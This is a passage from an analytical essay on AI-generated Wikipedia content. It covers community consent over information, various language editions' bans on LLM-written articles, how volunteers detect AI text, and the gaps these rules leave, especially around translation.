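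Supporters of filling gaps quickly can use both ideas. If publishers ignored a group for generations because they did not think its members worth listening to, requiring published sources carries that prejudice into the encyclopedia. If an encyclopedia has no article on a practice that matters to the group, outsiders have a harder time understanding what its members are talking about. On this view, editors who reject an imperfect article for inaccuracy are holding neglected groups to a standard the groups were never given the means to meet.

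The strongest reply is that an AI article increases coverage, but still without anyone consulting the group. The AI repeats what others, mostly outsiders, have written, and may fill the gaps with a neighbouring people's wedding customs. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed, extends Fricker's account to generative AI. It argues that the technology can repeat and amplify existing prejudice against some speakers, and can misread the experience of groups whose views are poorly represented in its training data.

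That reply is persuasive against articles written from memory, but less so against an AI draft that uses and links to the group's own newspapers, recorded interviews or local histories. Much of the injustice comes from poor choices of sources, which people were making long before AI. A draft based on the group's own sources might represent it better than an article based on the old travellers' accounts that a human editor would find first in a library.

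Caring more about neglected readers is a reason to spend more effort on their articles, but not to accept more errors in them. If true claims that reach these readers count double in the formula, *b* rises from 1 to 2, and the 8% limit in the earlier example rises to 1.8/11, or about 16%. But false claims hurt the same readers. If their losses count double too, *b*, *h*, *d* and *k* are 2, 8, 10 and 0.4, and the limit is 8% again.

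Accepting more errors would need a different argument, such as that a group benefits far more from a first article than from a later one. This is sometimes true, since a language's first article on malaria could matter more than the English edition's thousandth on a football season. But a wrong dose also does more harm when readers have no other source to check it against.

### Who may decide for a community

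Every version of the formula counts a true claim as a gain, but members of a community may not want some true, well-sourced information in an encyclopedia, such as the location of a burial site, the words of a ceremony or the uses of a medicinal plant. Goldman accepts that other values can outweigh the value of knowledge, and they plausibly should here.

The best-known statement of communities' claims over such information is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data easy to find and reuse, because it thought open data alone ignored Indigenous peoples' rights and the history of how outsiders collected the data. The principle of authority to control means that Indigenous peoples should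 have a say in how others use data about them. Publishing a thousand AI articles about a people without asking any of them would be hard to reconcile with this principle.

There are serious objections to a general right of consent. Members of a community disagree, and the person who answers an editor's email may not speak for the rest. Leaders could use a veto to keep out criticism, as governments and companies often try to do. Wikipedia's editors are not expected to get France's permission to write about France. Most of the information is already public, since editors could not otherwise cite it.

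The last objection is the weakest. An anthropologist may have published a ceremony's words without permission a century ago, and an article in the first search result exposes those words far more than a book in a university library does. The comparison with France also partly fails, because French people can read and correct the articles about them and publish replies that editors will accept as sources, while a people of a few thousand may be unable to do any of this, especially if the article is in a language most of them can't read.

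How much say a community has might reasonably depend on what the article covers. Editors don't need anyone's consent to report the length of a river or the result of an election. Restricted knowledge should stay out unless the people responsible for it agree, even if it is true and published. Histories, customs and descriptions of daily life fall between these cases. Asking the community about them takes little effort and would probably improve the article, since its members are the people most likely to notice a mistake. If they disagree, an editor can describe the disagreement.

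The quality of a whole language edition, unlike that of an article about a people, affects the written language itself, so its speakers have the strongest claim to decide. The Inari Saami volunteers show that a few hundred people can do it. A speaker who turns down 10,000 free articles may be making a sensible judgement about *h*, *d* and *k*, with better information than the outsider offering the articles.

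## What editors, platforms and researchers have decided

Most of the rules Wikipedia's editors have set for AI depend on how a text was written, not on its error rate. The editors have set no limit on errors like the ones the formula produces. In the English edition, an article written by a chatbot breaks the rules even if every sentence is true.

### The English edition's two guidelines

On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a two-sentence guideline, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted in full. It barred people from using a language model to write a new article "from scratch". It did not cover AI passages in existing articles, so it would not have applied to those about the beetle.

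Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors saw this guideline as a placeholder. Ilyas Lebleu, who helped found WikiProject AI Cleanup, wanted a stronger one. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, Lebleu recalls that a first attempt to expand the guideline failed, although editors recorded a consensus for something in its spirit. Meanwhile, administrators were receiving more and more reports about AI text. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu told Adair that such an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a person, even one who uses a language model. In the error-stock model, such an agent adds errors but no editors to fix them.

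Editors accepted Lebleu's proposal on 20 March 2026. 404 Media reports a vote of 40 to 2, while Adair gives no count but describes overwhelming support among more than 40 editors. Those who took part were roughly one in 6,400 of the accounts that edit the English edition each month. Participants in such discussions probably include many people who clean up AI text and few who would have read the missing articles.

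Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model "to generate or rewrite article content", in new articles and old ones. There are two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing, and use some of them after checking, if the model adds no content of its own. The first version allowed "refinements". Within a week the wording had become "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), which makes it harder to argue that the exception covers rewriting a whole paragraph.
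- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language edition.

Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation sets conditions for the second exception. The translator must know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, and must remove anything the model made up. The translator must also check the sources cited in the original, make sure the English text reflects them fairly, and credit the original article. Translators may keep a raw translation on a personal or draft page while they work on it, but must immediately tag it as needing review. Editors should assume that these conditions apply to every online translation tool unless they have confirmed that it doesn't use a language model.

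Both pages are guidelines, which editors should generally follow, "though exceptions may apply".

### Rules in other editions

Several other editions had also banned AI-written articles by mid-2026.

| Edition | Date | What editors may not do | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | November 2025 | Generate new articles from scratch | Most other things |
| German | February 2026 | Publish articles generated with a language model | Machine translation, finding errors, research |
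| English | March 2026 | Generate or rewrite article text | Basic copyediting, translation from other editions |
| Ukrainian | May 2026 | Generate or rewrite article text | Proofreading, checked translation, finding sources |
| Spanish | By 2026 | Create or expand articles with a language model | No comparable list of exceptions |

The German vote was much closer than the English one. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that almost two-thirds of participants supported the ban. The Ukrainian rules, described in InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), closely follow the English ones. The Spanish ban may be the strictest, judging by Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*.

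Other editions probably allow more mainly because their editors have not reached a decision. Russian editors first debated AI use in February 2023, when one of them warned that AI text might be worse than the machine translations they were already dealing with, according to *Using AI on the Russian Wikipedia* (VladimirPF, 2025). Volunteers on the Chinese edition created a page for an AI clean-up project on 29 September 2026, but 林 reports that it is only a placeholder and that a related project is still being planned. The smallest editions may have too few editors to hold a meaningful vote. The Greenlandic edition had one active administrator when the Language Committee closed it.

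### How volunteers find AI text

WikiProject AI Cleanup began in 2023 after Lebleu and a few others noticed unnatural writing in Wikipedia and produced similar text with ChatGPT, which gave them a set of stock phrases to look for. The project's members also helped write the March guideline.

The project's guide tells volunteers to look for suspicious wording, then rely on the cited sources to judge the text. For example, a volunteer might notice that an article on the Velna calls the river's valley "breathtaking", then find that the newspaper report cited for the flood never mentions the Velna. The tool WikiBlame can then show who added the passage. The guide recommends checking the article's first version and the same person's other recent additions, because someone who has pasted in one chatbot passage may well have pasted in more. It also recommends talking to the contributor and explaining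 the rules before anything else. If the job is too big for one person, the volunteer can ask for help on a public noticeboard.

Style alone is weak evidence that AI wrote a text. Alex Lum, an Australian who has edited Wikipedia for more than 20 years, told the magazine Information Age that many volunteers treat long dashes as a sign of AI, although Wikipedia's own style uses them. Under the March guideline, editors need more than stylistic evidence before they sanction anyone.

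The rule on fast deletion, which dates from August 2025, covers only leftover chatbot replies and other clear signs, such as odd technical markings and references that don't exist or make no sense. According to 林, an administrator must first rule out innocent explanations such as typing errors and dead links. Neither one bad reference nor a high score from an AI detector is enough for deletion. The article's creator can object on its discussion page and ask for a review after the deletion.

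These conditions protect careful writers from false accusations, but they also mean that fast deletion mostly removes conspicuous errors. The claim about the flood on the Velna, which cites a real newspaper and gives a plausible date, would stay until somebody checked the newspaper.

Some of the monitoring is automated. Since December 2025, a filter in the English edition has logged edits that may contain AI text, and since September 2026 it has also logged citations that may come from a chatbot. The warning that appears when someone pastes in chatbot text became standard in all the other editions on 8 October 2026. It may be the most useful of these measures for a small edition, because it needs no volunteers.

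### Why most editors chose a ban

The most common complaint is that AI text takes up editors' time. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their own contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. A reviewer of new articles, quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, felt "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Another complained that experienced editors spent an enormous amount of time clearing up fake references.

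These editors are comparing the AI article with a blank page, which requires no work from them. The argument is strong when contributors paste in text they haven't read, and much of what editors see is like this. It is weaker when the contributor has checked the text, because reviewing it then takes little more work than reviewing any other newcomer's article.

Lum is more concerned about Google, voice assistants and chatbots, which all draw on Wikipedia's articles, and warned that AI text risks creating a feedback loop. This is a reason to set *d*, the later harm from each false claim, high in the formula.

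Barkeep49, an influential pseudonymous editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) included a similar aim in its headline, protecting a "purely human-written corpus". The comparison here seems to be between human-written articles and chatbot answers, which readers can already get without Wikipedia.

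The argument is a good one for articles that repeat what a chatbot would say. But the English edition isn't purely human-written, since Ramsey's bot started most of the edition's articles on American towns. And if nobody has written about a subject, a rule that protects human writing leaves readers without an article on it.

Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the guideline for being simple and clear. A rule that allowed good AI drafts would be harder to apply, because somebody would have to decide which ones were good. David Lovett, an editor who also writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the rule wasn't strict enough.

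### Editors who wanted more room

Looser rules had more support when ChatGPT was new. Richard Knipel, a long-standing Wikipedia contributor, used it to draft the article "Artwork title" on 6 December 2022, about a week after its release. In 2023 the English edition's editors thought a ban would be too harsh because the tools could save them so much work. Knipel and another veteran, Andrew Lih, worried that Wikipedia was becoming less bold and resisting change by reflex. The journalist Stephen Harrison argued for accepting AI if its users disclosed it and people supervised it.

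They too were comparing the AI text with a blank page, but one in front of an experienced editor, who knows the rules and will rework the draft before anyone else reads it. By 2026 opinion had shifted, and Lebleu described "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry". That is understandable given that newcomers were now using the tools. Wiki Education reviewed newcomers' articles that had been flagged and found that in most of them nearly every cited sentence failed verification, so few of the writers can have reworked their drafts much.

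The rules still permit some of the AI uses that people were optimistic about earlier. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models covers uses that don't involve writing article text.

### The Wikimedia Foundation and Jimmy Wales

The Wikimedia Foundation leaves decisions about content to the editors. According to 404 Media, it has avoided blanket rules against AI, partly because Wikipedia already relies on some automation. In its April 2025 AI strategy, it promised not to "replace Wikipedia's human-curated knowledge with AI". In June 2025 it began testing AI summaries of articles, but halted the test the same month after editors objected, one of whom called it a "ghastly idea".

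The Foundation leaves the choice to each community, so it does not have to commit to any one comparison. Editors of the English edition can assume that somebody may write the article later, while editors of a small edition can assume that nobody will. This works well where there is a community to choose, but in an edition with two or three active editors, one newcomer with a translation program can make the choice for everyone in an afternoon.

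Wales, who sits on the Foundation's board, would not let AI edit articles directly. In June 2026 Wales told AFP that "you can't really trust it enough", Kitson reports, but suggested that AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. This would help only where a person could write the article once alerted. An alert might be all an interested editor needs to cover an election in a small country if the local press has reported on it well, but it would not help with the Velna, which produces no news.

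In August 2025, editors turned down another of Wales's ideas, which was to have AI give feedback to people whose drafts reviewers had rejected. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's sample feedback misidentified Wikipedia's policies, suggested sources that didn't exist and recommended citing press releases, which the policies forbid. Newer models would probably do better, but bad advice about sources would most harm newcomers writing on neglected subjects, where sources are hardest to find.

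### AI as a researcher

Wiki Education allows AI for research but warns against using it to draft. Its training module encourages people to use a chatbot to spot what an article lacks, find relevant sources and work out how to get them. At the organisation's September 2026 panel, Sage Ross gave one reason for the warning. Editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject, and AI text passes that test whether or not the person submitting it knows the subject.

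Wiki Education compares an AI draft with the article a student would otherwise write. It can do this because it has students, with teachers, deadlines and university libraries. In that setting, an AI draft replaces a better article that somebody was about to produce, so the formula's *k* is high. It is much lower for a subject that no student will ever pick.

The journalist Bill Adair counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him. In a November 2026 essay for Nieman Lab, he still argued that Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because AI is good at finding "tidbits in the far corners of the internet" and can add context and balance. He thinks this could help overworked editors.

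Adair was comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia's short, human-written article about him. He couldn't improve that article himself because Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy stops people from editing their own biographies. He also thought Grok's prose was terrible. An editor who used a model to find obscure sources, then read them and wrote the article themselves, would satisfy Adair, Wiki Education and the March guideline. This approach would work for the woman who ran a school in the 1840s if someone had scanned the old biographies, but it would not help with a survey that exists only on paper.

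### People who build the programs

Sverker Johansson defended Lsjbot as a correction for volunteers' tendency to write about what interests them. He was comparing its short articles with having no article. Without the bot, a Cebuano reader who looked up a river would find nothing instead of three sentences.

The March guideline covers only language models, so it doesn't apply to such bots, though they still need prior approval and a person to supervise them. An approved template bot could therefore write that the Velna is 32 kilometres long and cite the database, while an editor who had a chatbot write the same sentence would break the rule. The distinction makes some sense, because a template can't invent details such as an Ottoman bridge.

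People who build tools with language models use different comparisons to judge them. FutureHouse compared its gene articles with existing ones written by people, while the Stanford researchers behind STORM asked editors whether it would help them prepare their own articles. Jonathan Zimmermann of the Open Knowledge Association defends AI translation by pointing to basic articles that the Spanish and Portuguese editions lack, so the alternative is no article in that language, although a good one exists in another.

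### Academic critics

Researchers who criticise AI's effect on Wikipedia are often more concerned about the companies that use its text than about AI-written articles. *An endangered species* (2025), based on interviews with experts, found that Wikipedia's role in training language models is unclear, and raised ethical questions about volunteers' labour and whose views the data represent. It called for technology companies to be more open about how they use such data.

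Elena Simperl and Neal Reeves have also studied whether chatbots are replacing Wikipedia. They compared page views in 12 languages, six from places where ChatGPT was available and six from places where it wasn't. According to King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025), Wikipedia use did not fall after ChatGPT's release, but it grew more slowly where ChatGPT was available. Wales has since said that human traffic has fallen by 8%.

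Their results matter for the comparison with a chatbot's answer, because if most readers still come to Wikipedia, a missing article leaves many of them without an answer. Reeves wants a new social contract in which sites like Wikipedia keep more control over the text that AI companies train on. The underlying question is whether an encyclopedia keeps enough volunteers to write its missing articles.

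### What the rules leave open

The English guideline applies equally to the schoolteacher's article and the invented history of the hamlet. The schoolteacher's article is still AI-generated text, even if an editor checks every sentence against the scanned biographies. The guideline leaves room for exceptions, which might cover a project like this, but somebody would have to ask for one.

Volunteers would probably not notice the schoolteacher's article, because they look for failed footnotes and it has none. Its author has little reason to mention the model, since that would mean admitting to breaking the rule. Max Spero, whose company makes the detector Pangram, warned Wiki Education's panel that failing to disclose AI use could create much more distrust, but a ban discourages disclosure.

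The rules on writing also do little about AI text in the sources that articles cite. An editor can write an article without AI and still cite one of the AI-generated news sites that French volunteers are now removing from footnotes.

Translation is the largest gap in the rules. If the Albanian edition has an article on the Velna that cites the government survey, an editor who reads Albanian may have a chatbot translate the article into English, provided the editor also checks the survey. If the Albanian edition has no article, the same editor may not have the chatbot summarise the survey in English, although working directly from the survey would remove a step where errors could enter.

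The exception presumably rests on the assumption that editors elsewhere have already accepted the original article, which is fair for French or German. In an edition where nobody checks new pages, a chatbot may have written the original, and the exception would then let its text into English through a translation from, say, Albanian. A translator who followed the conditions would catch the errors, but the Open Knowledge Association's paid translators sometimes didn't check their sources, even though they were instructed to.

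The exception can't fill a gap that exists in every edition, such as the hamlet's history. It helps most with subjects that are well covered in another language but missing from English, and it requires someone who knows both languages. A raw translation from Inari Saami could wait a long time for a reviewer.

The English conditions also apply only to translations into English. An article translated from English into Fulfulde or Igbo falls under the rules of the receiving edition, if it has any. 林 lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek as covered by the new paste warning, but not Google Translate. Someone who knows no Fulfulde can still paste in an article that confuses January with June. Unless the Fulfulde edition has its own rule against this, its few volunteers will have to argue each case separately.
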